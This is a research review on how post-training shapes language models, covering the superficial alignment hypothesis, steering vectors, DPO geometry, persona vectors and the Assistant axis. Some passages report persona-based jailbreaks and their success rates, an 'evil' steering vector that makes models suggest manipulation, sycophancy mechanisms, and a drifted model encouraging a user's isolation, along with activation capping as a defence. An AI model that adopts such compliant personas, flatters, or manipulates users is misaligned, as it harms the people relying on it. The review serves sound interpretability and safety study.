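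The removal of em dashes is therefore weak evidence about the structure of style. Some small change to a model's billions of weights will almost always lower a single number, such as the rate of one habit, whether style as a whole has one dimension or a thousand. But 3,700 tells do not imply 3,700 dimensions either, because phrases overlap and often become more common together. For example, Astra tends to qualify its claims, and that one tendency could increase the rate of "need not", "not necessarily" and many similar phrases.

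A better test is to alter one thing and see how many habits change with it. Kannike's interventions come closest to this, and their results are mixed. Steering along one direction, together with a plain-style prompt, lowered a score that combines many habits. This suggests that some of them share a component, although the prompt must account for part of the effect. Reversing four neurons reduced only the "not X, but Y" habit, so at least part of that construction seems to have a separate mechanism.

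## From base model to assistant with a small change

Post-training as a whole changes a model's behaviour a great deal, far more than removing one habit changes an assistant. But researchers who compare base models with assistants keep finding that small changes account for much of the difference. They have measured these changes in training examples, bytes, tokens and activation vectors, and a change that is small by one measure can be large by another.

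### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In the LIMA study, Zhou and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a base model on 1,000 examples and obtained a capable assistant. Their explanation became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Its central claim is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", while alignment (here meaning post-training) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when interacting with users (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*).

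Supporters point to how few examples fine-tuning needs, how few parameters it changes, and how well a prompt alone can make a base model behave like an assistant. Critics object that "knowledge" and "capabilities" have no precise meaning here. Some of them, including Lambert, took the hypothesis to predict that a few examples would bring a model close to its best performance. They found that on many tasks models keep improving with much more training.

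Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace the disputed words with a length. Let θ be a model's weights, T a task and δ a target score. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program P that reaches the target when it has access to the weights:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

The hypothesis is that many tasks that would need a very long program from scratch need only a short one given a pretrained model. The program may contain compressed training examples, adapter weights or a compressed prompt, so program length is a common measure for all the supporters' evidence.

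No method can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers searched for short programs and treated their lengths as upper bounds. For Olmo3-32B, an open base model, a program of 4,358 bits raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from under 30% to 72.2%. That is 545 bytes, about the size of a short English paragraph. The best scores on instruction following came from programs of just over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

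Post-training made the programs much shorter. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and 25 million to reach its best score on instruction following. The post-trained version gained almost nothing from programs longer than 10,000 bits. Some of this effect may occur because the post-training data included the training data for both tests.

A change made by a short program or with few trainable parameters can still affect many activation directions. Even a 545-byte prompt can shift activations along many directions at every layer.

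### Comparing two models token by token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) made the best-known direct comparison of base models and assistants in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a chat model answer a question using greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely token. Then, at each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and noted where it ranked the chat model's next token.

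They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked its token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower. For example, if an answer begins "Thank you for asking" and the base model ranks these four words 60th, 1st, 1st and 2nd, the first position is shifted, the next two are unshifted and the last is marginal.

Across 1,000 examples with Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. Lin and colleagues put the shifted share at roughly 5% to 7% in three pairs of models, two of which included a base model and a version that had only supervised fine-tuning. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and the start of "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Most words that conveyed an answer's facts were unshifted. In one example about a dog breed,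 the base model's first choices included "Chihuahua" and the figures for the dog's weight and length.

The differences were largest at the start of an answer. After about five tokens, the chat model's chosen token had an average rank below 5 in the base model's predictions, and towards the end the base model gave it a probability close to 1.

These figures make the two models look more alike than they are when each writes alone. The base model was always given the chat model's preceding text, so it never had to recover from a bad start of its own. If 6% of the tokens in a 200-token answer are shifted, the base model would probably have written something else in twelve places, and any of them could change the rest of the answer. Many tokens are also almost fully determined by grammar or the preceding words, so any two competent models would agree on them.

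Nor can the ranks show whether twelve shifted tokens result from one internal shift or from twelve unrelated ones.

Lin and colleagues answered the first of these doubts with a second experiment, in which the base model wrote the whole answer. Each question came after a fixed prompt containing general instructions and three example answers in a typical assistant style, which agree to help, give background, list the details, and end with a summary and any warnings. With this prompt, base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their official chat versions on a set of 1,000 varied instructions. So the base models could write a whole answer in the right form after seeing a few examples.

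Both experiments used models from 2023, and post-training has since become more extensive. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that post-trained models predicted human behaviour less well than their base models did. The gap widened across successive generations of Qwen, a family of open models. Comparisons on Llama 2 may therefore understate how much post-training changes a newer model.

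### Supplying only the uncertain tokens

If a chat model differs from its base model at only a few positions, another model could supply just those tokens. *Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) tested this by combining a large base model with a much smaller chat model. The base model writes until the probability of its most likely token falls below a threshold, such as 0.4. The small chat model then inserts one word, and the base model continues.

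The method works because a base model tends to be uncertain where its chat version would disagree with it. When Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1 on mathematics problems, its chat version chose a different token more than 90% of the time. Selecting positions where the top token's probability was below 0.5 caught over 80% of the positions where the two models chose differently, while selecting only 11% of all positions. The table shows average scores on eleven benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

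| Family (large, small) | Large base model | Small chat model | Large base model with nudging | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B, 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B, 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B, 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

One benchmark task is to join the last letters of several words. The large Gemma base model solved 6.7% of these problems and the small chat model 4.7%, but together they solved 86%, more than the large chat model's 82%. The base model evidently had most of the ability but needed help to use it. This strongly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis on such tasks. It is weaker evidence about the size of the internal change, because the small chat model had itself been post-trained and also determined when each answer ended.

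Research on the diversity of answers helps explain why a few words can change a model's output so much. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures how many plausible continuations a model has at each step, using the exponential of its average entropy. This branching factor is 12 if the model always spreads its probability evenly over twelve tokens, and 1 if it always gives a single token all the probability. Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and by as much as a factor of ten at the start of an answer, from 12 to 1.2. Beginning a base model's answer with a typical assistant word such as "Sure" also reduced it. On this account, post-training makes certain openings very likely, and the base model already had few plausible continuations after those openings.

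In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) adds that both base and chat models narrow their own choices as they write. When Yang replaced either kind of model's text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model went on writing. The differences that Lin and colleagues observed may therefore fade partly because any text becomes more predictable as it gets longer. Yang also switched between a base model and its chat version token by token, which gave better combinations of diversity and quality than changing the sampling settings of either model alone.

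### Training vectors on a frozen base model

Prompts and nudging words act through the text, but *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, an experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, acted directly on the activations. It left every weight of Qwen3-4B-Base frozen and trained one fixed steering vector for each of the model's 36 layers. Each vector has 2,560 numbers, which makes 92,160 trainable numbers in a model of about four billion weights. A larger version trained three vectors per layer (after the attention part, after the MLP and at the end of the layer), for about 276,000 numbers in total.

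The author trained the vectors much as one fine-tunes a model, by making the text of example conversations more likely. The examples came from Tulu 3, a public collection of fine-tuning data, and each of the eleven runs used 100, 1,250, 5,000 or 20,000 of them. A penalty on the vectors' size kept them small in most runs. Training took between fifteen minutes and about three hours on one consumer graphics card. Two runs produced gibberish.

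Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the other nine on 25 short conversations for instruction following, helpfulness, coherence and whether they ended their turns properly. The steered base model answered questions, referred to itself as an AI assistant and came close to the official chat version of Qwen3-4B on this simple test. Runs with three vectors per layer scored about half a point higher than runs with one. More data did not help, and runs with 20,000 examples were worse at ending their turns than some runs with far fewer. The author found a run with 1,250 examples better in use than a run with 100 that the judge scored higher, and warns against reading much into the scores.

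The steered model's main weakness was ending its turns. To stop, a model has to produce a special end marker, but the steered model often failed to produce it and began writing the user's next message. This happened most in long conversations and after repetitive requests, such as one sum after another. The author's preferred run, with its vectors scaled up by 1.5, typically managed six to eight exchanges before it started writing the user's messages. One possible cause is that the author trained the vectors on both sides of each conversation, which trained them to make the user's messages more likely too.

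Changing the vectors' strength affected more than the assistant character. Reversing them still produced conversations, but with far fewer end markers. At three times the normal strength, the model tended to write in Spanish, and above about four times, it ended its answer immediately. A direction that controlled only how much the model acted as an assistant should not change the language, so these vectors mixed several properties.

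The post suggests that training reliably finds a fairly low-dimensional "assistant vector", but its measurements give mixed support for this. Vectors trained on smaller datasets were most similar to the model's representation of the word "user", while those trained on 20,000 examples were most similar to "assistant", and the runs with 100 examples differed in other ways. So different sets of vectors could produce similar behaviour, as Wang, Engels and colleagues found when they trained vectors for narrower tasks.

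The author's most important caveat is that the vectors are far smaller than the difference between the activations of the real base and chat models. The vectors typically had a length of around 0.5 in the first layers and became shorter in later ones. In a chart in the post, the difference between the models is roughly 400 to 1,000 after the first five layers. The author concludes that the two kinds of tuning probably work by very different mechanisms.

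The two sizes are not directly comparable, because a difference between two models builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer, while each vector's length measures only what is added at one point. But even if all 36 vectors pointed the same way, they would add up to at most 18, or 54 with three per layer, so later layers would have to amplify them greatly to produce a difference of 400. The experiment therefore shows that a small change is enough to produce much of an assistant's behaviour in short conversations, though post-training may have produced that behaviour through a much larger change. Studies of the Assistant axis, the direction from other characters to the default assistant, examine the finished chat model instead.

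### Which layers carry the change

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, looked for the change inside real models by activation patching. This means running two models on the same text, copying the activations of one layer from the first model into the second, and letting the second model's later layers continue from there. Chaudhury copied activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into the base model, one layer at a time, for 80 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, with preferred answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻, the outcome was

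Δ = ln p(y⁺ | x) − ln p(y⁻ | x)

A patch that raises Δ makes the base model favour the preferred answer more strongly. Patching the middle layers raised Δ most, while patching early or late layers had little effect. Chaudhury then predicted the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer, using a regression that sets unhelpful coefficients to zero. Only layer 8 of the sixteen layers (numbered from 0) kept a nonzero coefficient.

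To test whether the effect was also low-dimensional, Chaudhury applied singular value decomposition to the chat model's activations and patched in a version built from only the four strongest components. This gave an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the complete activations.

The four components summarise the chat model's activations as a whole rather than their difference from the base model's. Strong components may describe features that both models share, so the test does not establish that the difference has rank four. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for how much of the variance the components cover, about 15% in the text and 98.6% in a table. In the regression, the coefficient of layer 8 is negative, so larger distances there went with smaller gains. Δ compares two fixed answers, so it does not test whether the patched model would write sensible text of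 its own.

Other experiments place the change elsewhere. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. Laubrock trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from the activations, and compared them with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. In every model, probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, including negated ones. Several base models still judged negated statements badly, and post-training corrected their answers. But when the models had to say whether a German text came from a person or an AI, their answers distinguished the two less well after post-training.

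In both cases the information was already in the base model, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. But the changes extended beyond the last layers. In two models whose developers had released checkpoints from each stage, the change in how the models judged authorship arose during supervised fine-tuning and depended on weights in the early layers. The repair of negated statements depended on weights in the middle layers. The layers where post-training acts thus seem to vary with the behaviour, so a result from a single layer of one small model is a poor guide to other behaviours or models.

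Post-training can also strengthen a mechanism that the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B has a mechanism for agreeing with an opinion stated in the prompt. Post-training amplified the components that carry the opinion and left those that retrieve the correct answer essentially unchanged.

### Why DPO looks like a fixed shift

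There is also a mathematical argument that DPO should move activations along a single direction. Take a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, each one token long. Let h be the final hidden state, the activation from which the model computes its logits, and let e_y be the output vector of token y. The logit of y is h·e_y, so its log-probability is

ln π(y | x) = h·e_y − ln Z

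where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The two tokens share the same h and the same Z, so Z cancels when one subtracts:

ln π(y⁺ | x) − ln π(y⁻ | x) = h·v, where v = e₊ − e₋

DPO compares this gap with the corresponding gap c in a frozen copy of the starting model. With S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and a constant β that sets the strength of the training, the loss and its gradient are

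L = −ln S(β(h·v − c))

∇L = −β S(−β(h·v − c)) v

Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes h along v. The prompt affects the size of the push, but the direction depends only on the two tokens.

Take e₊ = (2, 0, 1) and e₋ = (0, 1, 1), so that v = (2, −1, 0), and let h = (1, 1, 3). The gap h·v is 1. At the start of training, c is also 1, and with β = 1 the gradient is −½v. A step of size 0.2 moves h by 0.1v, to (1.2, 0.9, 3), and the gap grows to 1.5. In practice, training moves h only indirectly, by changing the weights.

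Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) generalise from this result, arguing that DPO mostly adds one nearly fixed vector to the hidden states, which changes a model's behaviour but not its beliefs. They trained Llama-2-7B with DPO and report that subtracting an average preference vector from its hidden states nearly restored the original model's behaviour. In the upper layers, one singular value of the change was much larger than the others. Adding a preference vector to the original model also improved it, up to a moderate strength. This is weaker evidence for a shared direction, because they apparently built the vector from each example's preferred and rejected tokens, so it already favoured the right token.

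The algebra does not show that all prompts share a direction. If another prompt has a different pair of tokens, with v′ = (1, 2, 0), then v′ is perpendicular to the first v, so moving along v leaves the second prompt's gap unchanged. A single shift can work for both prompts only if the preference vectors in the training data mostly point the same way. They might if the preferred answers often begin with the same few words.

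Whole answers cause a further difficulty. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, each with its own context:

ln π(y | x) = Σ_t ln π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Until the two answers first differ, their terms are identical and cancel. At the first difference, the two tokens still have the same context, and the gap is h·v as before. From then on the contexts differ, so every token has its own hidden state and its own Z, and nothing cancels. The gradient of one token's log-probability with respect to its hidden state is

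e_(y_t) − Σ_k π(k) e_k

which is the token's output vector minus the average of all output vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. This direction changes from token to token and also shifts as the model learns. Two answers of 200 tokens can therefore contribute several hundred directions.

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) note the same limits in *MetaSteer*: the single-token formula is exact only where two answers first diverge, and a direction common to all examples depends on an additional approximation. The derivation also concerns the final hidden state, so it cannot explain effects that originate in early or middle layers. DPO may still produce a nearly fixed shift in particular cases, but the loss function does not guarantee this, so researchers have to measure it.

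### Style and honesty in preference training

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) provide one such measurement in *The Anatomy of Alignment*. To find out which concepts preference training uses, they made it act through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can label many of these features, for example as "code comments" or "dashes and em-dashes in text".

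They froze the chat models Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it and trained an adapter at one layer. For each token, the adapter reads the activation x and produces a vector of adjustments a, raising some features and lowering others. The autoencoder's decoder D turns these back into a shift:

x′ = x + D(a(x))

The training used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen reference model, on a public set of answer pairs. A fixed steering vector reduced the preference loss much less than the adapter did, which is evidence against a single constant shift being enough. The adapter adjusted an average of 95 features per token in the smaller model and 58 in the larger.

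A language model then used the features' descriptions to sort them into groups, including style features, such as those for markdown, lists and punctuation, and alignment features, which concerned ethics, safety and honesty. The adapter raised the share of active features related to style by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger, and cut the share related to alignment by 44% and 54%, respectively. To find out which adjustments mattered, Ferrao and colleagues switched off one group at a time and measured the preference loss, where lower is better.

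| Adjustments switched off | Loss, 2B model | Loss, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both | 5.45 | 4.10 |

Without an adapter, the losses were 6.99 and 6.09. On average, switching off a style feature raised the loss about 37 times as much as switching off an alignment feature in the smaller model, and about 6 times as much in the larger. The em dash feature was among the ten that the smaller model's adapter amplified most, which suggests one way preference training could create or strengthen a habit of using em dashes.

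This does not mean that ordinary preference training ignores honesty. The starting models had already gone through post-training, so they may have had less to gain from alignment features. The language model that sorted the features agreed only moderately with human labels. The adapter lowered the loss, but the larger model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero, and its win rate in a test of general answers fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Full SimPO training of the same model left its mathematics intact, so the adapter may have exploited style more crudely than training all the weights would.

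Ferrao and colleagues also trained new adapters that could not use style features. Scores on a truthfulness test rose from 56.1% to 60.1% in the smaller model but barely changed in the larger one, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The larger model's win rate recovered only to 5.6%. Style features therefore caused some of the damage, but most of it remained without them.

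## Persona space and the Assistant axis

A few small trained vectors can make a base model behave like an assistant, but they do not show how a finished chat model represents the assistant's character. To study this, researchers have a chat model play different characters and compare its activations across them. The term "persona" has no agreed definition, but in this research it means a character or disposition that shows in a model's writing. Researchers use it for both single traits, such as sycophancy, and whole roles, such as a pirate.

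### From a trait description to a direction

Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the difference-in-means method for character traits and called the results persona vectors. As Lambert describes it, the procedure needs only the name of a trait and a short description, such as excessive agreeableness and flattery for sycophancy. A strong language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one that asks for the trait and one that suppresses it. The model under study answers the same questions under both prompts. At each layer, the researchers average the activations over each answer's tokens, then take the difference in means between the two sets of answers as a candidate persona vector. They keep the vector from the layer where adding it changes behaviour most.

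Lambert illustrates the effect with a vector for "evil". Adding half of the vector makes a model's advice slightly less ethical, adding 1.5 times the vector leads it to suggest manipulation, and adding 2.5 times leads to extreme and apparently enthusiastic harm. Before the model has written anything, the projection of the last prompt token's activation onto the vector also predicts how strongly the answer will express the trait.

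The same projection can track how fine-tuning changes a model's character. Suppose a persona vector v points along the unit vector v̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and fine-tuning moves the average activation from (1, 2) to (4, 3). The change is (3, 1), and its projection onto v̂ is 2.6. The projection leaves out the perpendicular part of the change, which has length 1.8. Chen and colleagues found that shifts along persona vectors predict how fine-tuning changes a model's character, including the broadly harmful characters that can result from narrow training data. They also used the vectors to flag training examples likely to cause a shift, and to prevent shifts by adding v during fine-tuning. The added vector already supplies the shift, so the weights don't have to change as much to produce it.

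The traits are not fully separate. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that persona vectors shift together during fine-tuning, so a rise along one does not prove that only that trait has changed. *Personality Vector* (2025) offers further evidence that prompting and fine-tuning change character in similar ways. When one model received a personality through its prompt and another through fine-tuning, their hidden states had a cosine similarity above 0.90 at every layer. But activations from two versions of a model often share a large component regardless of personality. Comparing each version's shift from the original model would be a stricter test.

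Estimates of how many dimensions character has differ across studies of small sets of vectors. Feng and colleagues, as reported by Lambert, extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions. Opposite ends pointed in nearly opposite directions (outgoing and solitary had a cosine similarity of −0.843), while vectors from different dimensions were close to perpendicular. The ten vectors therefore amounted to roughly five independent directions. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) found an effective rank between 1.85 and 3.74 for eight persona vectors, depending on the model. Effective rank measures how evenly variance is spread across directions. For eight vectors, it equals eight if all directions carry the same variance and approaches one if a single direction dominates. Psychologists designed the Big Five to be largely independent, so the count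 depends partly on which traits researchers choose.

### Mapping 275 characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) sampled characters much more widely. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 human and non-human roles, from editor and gamer to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Combining every prompt with every question gave 1,200 answers per role. To capture the default assistant, they asked the same questions with each of four neutral system prompts, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt, which gave another 1,200 answers.

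A judge model labeled each answer as full role-play, partial role-play (the model played the role but still called itself an AI) or no role-play. Lu and colleagues grouped each role's full and partial answers separately, so a role such as "robot" could produce two vectors, and discarded any group with fewer than ten answers. They computed a role vector for each remaining group by averaging the activations at a middle layer over all answer tokens. They then subtracted the mean role vector from each role vector and computed the principal components of the result.

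| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role vectors | 448 | 463 | 377 |
| Components needed for 70% of the variance | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| First component, one end | bohemian, trickster, bard | bohemian, wanderer, trickster | ghost, hermit, wraith |
| First component, other end | engineer, analyst, researcher | evaluator, examiner, reviewer | interpreter, tutor, evaluator |
| Second component, one end | chef, bartender, playwright | swarm, hive, egregore | avatar, egregore, swarm |
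| Second component, other end | synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | procrastinator, amateur, teenager | teenager, amateur, fool |

These numbers are small, since covering 70% of the variance among Llama's 377 role vectors would have taken more than 260 components if the variance had been spread evenly over all the directions they can span. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles and needed four components each for Gemma and Qwen, and seven for Llama.

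Models don't share a coordinate system, so to compare components, Lu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each component and every role vector within a model, then correlated these similarities across models. The first component was similar in all three models, with every pairwise correlation above 0.92. The second was similar in Qwen and Llama (0.89), where it seems to contrast collective beings with individuals, but Gemma's was different. Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with those of the other two models.

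### What averaging removes

The percentages above describe differences between averages, and a single answer contains much more variation. One can think of an answer's activation as a sum:

h = m + p + q + e

Here m is common to all answers, p depends on the role, q on the question, and e on everything else about the answer, such as its wording, length and topic. Because every role received the same questions, subtracting the mean over roles removes m and most of q. Averaging over N answers divides the variance of e by N if e varies independently from answer to answer.

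For illustration, suppose that e has 30 times the variance of p. In single answers, the role accounts for 1/31 of their combined variance, or about 3%. In averages over ten answers, the smallest number that Lu and colleagues accepted, it accounts for 25%, and in averages over 1,200 answers, about 98%. Averaging makes a weak but consistent signal visible, but it also removes part of what makes a character. If a pirate answers a question about grief gently and a question about money greedily, the average blends the two reactions. Features that only accompany a role, such as a pirate's frequent mentions of ships, do not average out, so they become part of the role vector.

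Lu and colleagues also analyzed 18,777 assistant answers to prompts from a public chat dataset. The persona components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. They suggest that most of the rest concerns content and syntax. A few dimensions therefore capture most of the differences between average characters, but less than half of the variance in activations when a model answers ordinary questions.

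Even so, this share is much larger than expected by chance. Llama's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so a random subspace with one dimension per role vector would capture less than 5% of the variance on average. Since the model was mostly answering as the assistant, the variation along persona directions probably also reflects differences between tasks, such as between writing a poem and fixing code.

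### Where the default assistant sits

Lu and colleagues then projected the default assistant's average activation onto the components, scaling each so that the two most extreme roles were at 0 and 1. The assistant was 0.03 from one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. The main way characters differ therefore seems to be how much they resemble the assistant.

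The Assistant axis is defined more directly, as the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean of all the vectors for full role-play. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. This is a close match for a space with so many dimensions, but at a cosine of 0.71, about half of the axis's squared length still lies outside the first component.

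The match also fails in some models. In Llama 3.1 70B, a predecessor of the Llama model in the main study, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from others, and the default assistant was not at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the axis by subtraction. But subtracting any two averages gives an axis, so finding an Assistant axis this way does not show that a model's characters differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant. Steering is needed to show that the axis affects behaviour.

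### Steering, drift and capping

Lu and colleagues tested steering on 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. The models usually still identified as an AI while playing these roles, but did so less often when steered away from the assistant. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it, but under steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Llama invented human and non-human identities about equally often, while Gemma more often invented non-human ones. Strong steering made the models' prose mystical and theatrical. Steering along the axis therefore moves a model away from the assistant, but the character it adopts instead depends on the model and the prompt.

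Steering models towards the assistant made them harder to manipulate with jailbreaks that tell a model to adopt a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Across 1,100 of these jailbreaks, unsteered models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone. Steering significantly reduced the jailbreaks' success rate, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless. Refusals increased only slightly, and only in some cases.

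Models can also move along the axis without steering or a jailbreak. In conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the user, the models stayed near the assistant end during coding and most writing tasks. They drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy or explored whether AI systems have inner experiences. The latest user message predicted the position of the next answer fairly well (R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but predicted the change from the previous answer poorly (R² of 0.10). This suggests that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on earlier drift.

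Harmful answers are more likely when a model is far from the assistant, but distance alone does not determine them. When a model first played one of the 275 roles and then received a harmful request, its position during the first answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52. The "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Other directions must therefore encode some of the difference between good and bad characters.

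To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum for the position along the axis. They call this activation capping. With v as the axis scaled to length 1 and τ as the minimum, the rule is

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Let v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 4. The activation (2, 5) has a projection of 5.2, so the rule does not change it. The activation (3, 1) has a projection of 2.6, so the rule adds 1.4v and moves it to (3.84, 2.12), whose projection is exactly 4. Unlike ordinary steering, capping changes only activations whose projections are below the minimum τ, and it raises those projections only to τ.

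Capping worked only when applied to several layers at once (eight of Qwen's 64 and sixteen of Llama's 80). With the best settings, it cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose those settings by comparing results on the same kinds of tests, so the 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic. They also replayed several conversations in which a model had drifted. In one, uncapped Llama encouraged a simulated user's growing isolation, but with capping it suggested seeking contact with other people.

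Beckmann and Butlin tested how a character persists from one turn to the next. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious, and edited the stored information that later tokens read through attention. They shifted only the entries for the model's earlier answers, by about 15% along the Assistant axis. When they asked ten times who it was, the edited model always called itself a language model, while the unedited one always called itself a "ghost in the machine". This small experiment used only one conversation, but it suggests that a model partly reconstructs its current character from the activations behind its earlier answers.

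### Structure beyond one axis

A single axis can control how assistant-like a model is while hiding differences between characters. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for finer structure in the features of sparse autoencoders. They compared Gemma-3-4B-IT when it answered as the default assistant, played one of four roles (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog), and wrote a story about a character. Filtering left 108 features at an early layer, 225 at a middle layer and 196 at a later layer.

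The role-playing model shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the assistant at the three layers, while the story-writing model shared only 1, 7 and 4. Steering with some of the features could bring the assistant back in the middle of role-play. For example, a model playing a dog commented on how it would portray the dog instead of speaking as the dog. On this account, a role adds features to the assistant, and these additions grow more specific in later layers. A character in a story lacks most of the assistant's features, even though the same model writes its words.

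The contrast is partly due to the filtering. Danilov and colleagues wanted features that distinguish the settings, so they discarded those that were about equally common in all of them. This removed much of what the assistant, the roles and the stories share, but it cannot explain why the roles overlapped with the assistant so much more than the stories did.

Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, argue that representing even a single persona takes several directions. They train a classifier to distinguish activations from prompts with and without a persona instruction, remove the direction it relies on, and train a new classifier on what remains. They repeat this until the classifiers do little better than chance. The removed directions form the persona's subspace. To strengthen or weaken the persona, they multiply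 the part of an activation that lies in this subspace by a number β, where β = 1 leaves the activation unchanged.

On Llama-3-8B, Malik and ElSherief's method lowered emoji use by 54% and raised it by 71%, compared with 17% and 30% for a single difference-in-means vector. But the single vector had the larger effect on refusal, reducing it by 22% compared with 4%. The methods also differ in how they steer, as well as in how many directions they use. Malik and ElSherief attribute their method's advantage to scaling what is already present in an activation, whereas ordinary steering adds a fixed amount, but a single direction could be scaled too. Their classifiers also used activations from the whole prompt, including the persona instruction, so some of the directions may reflect only its wording. The experiments therefore show that information about a persona extends over several directions,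 but not that expressing the persona requires all of them.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on insecure code reduced the number of effective directions along which it represented different personas.

### Persona directions before post-training

To test whether post-training creates persona space, Lu and colleagues ran answers written by the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through the base model and repeated their analysis. The base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the chat model's, and the default assistant's answers again lay at one end of the first component. This shows that the base model distinguishes characters along nearly the same directions. Because it was processing text written by the chat model, the result does not show that it would play those characters in the same way.

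Steering gives some evidence about what the Assistant axis represents in base models. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions as they completed openings such as "My job is to". The steered completions mentioned helpful professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious purposes less often. With the opening "I would describe myself as", traits such as friendly and kind became more common. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis mainly builds on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that post-training adds further associations, including being an AI.

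*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines when such directions appear. The researchers extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. Base models do not reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue a text about what Alex would do. They then added each vector to the checkpoint it came from and measured how much more strongly that checkpoint's text expressed the trait.

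Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining. They may form earlier, since the method cannot find them until the model can write coherent text that expresses the trait. The traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, while the one for humour still had little effect at the end of pretraining.

Vectors from early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining. This is far above the value expected for two random vectors in thousands of dimensions, but more than 90% of the early vector's squared length is orthogonal to the later vector. As in the experiments with different random seeds, quite different vectors can have similar effects. The early vectors' ability to steer the finished model therefore does not prove that the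 model kept the same representation throughout training.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues applied the pretraining vectors to OLMo-3 after each stage of post-training (supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning). Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of only the impoliteness vector. DPO removed much of the effect of the evil and sycophancy vectors, and reinforcement learning reduced it only slightly further. The researchers conclude that pretraining creates the directions and post-training adjusts how strongly the model expresses them.

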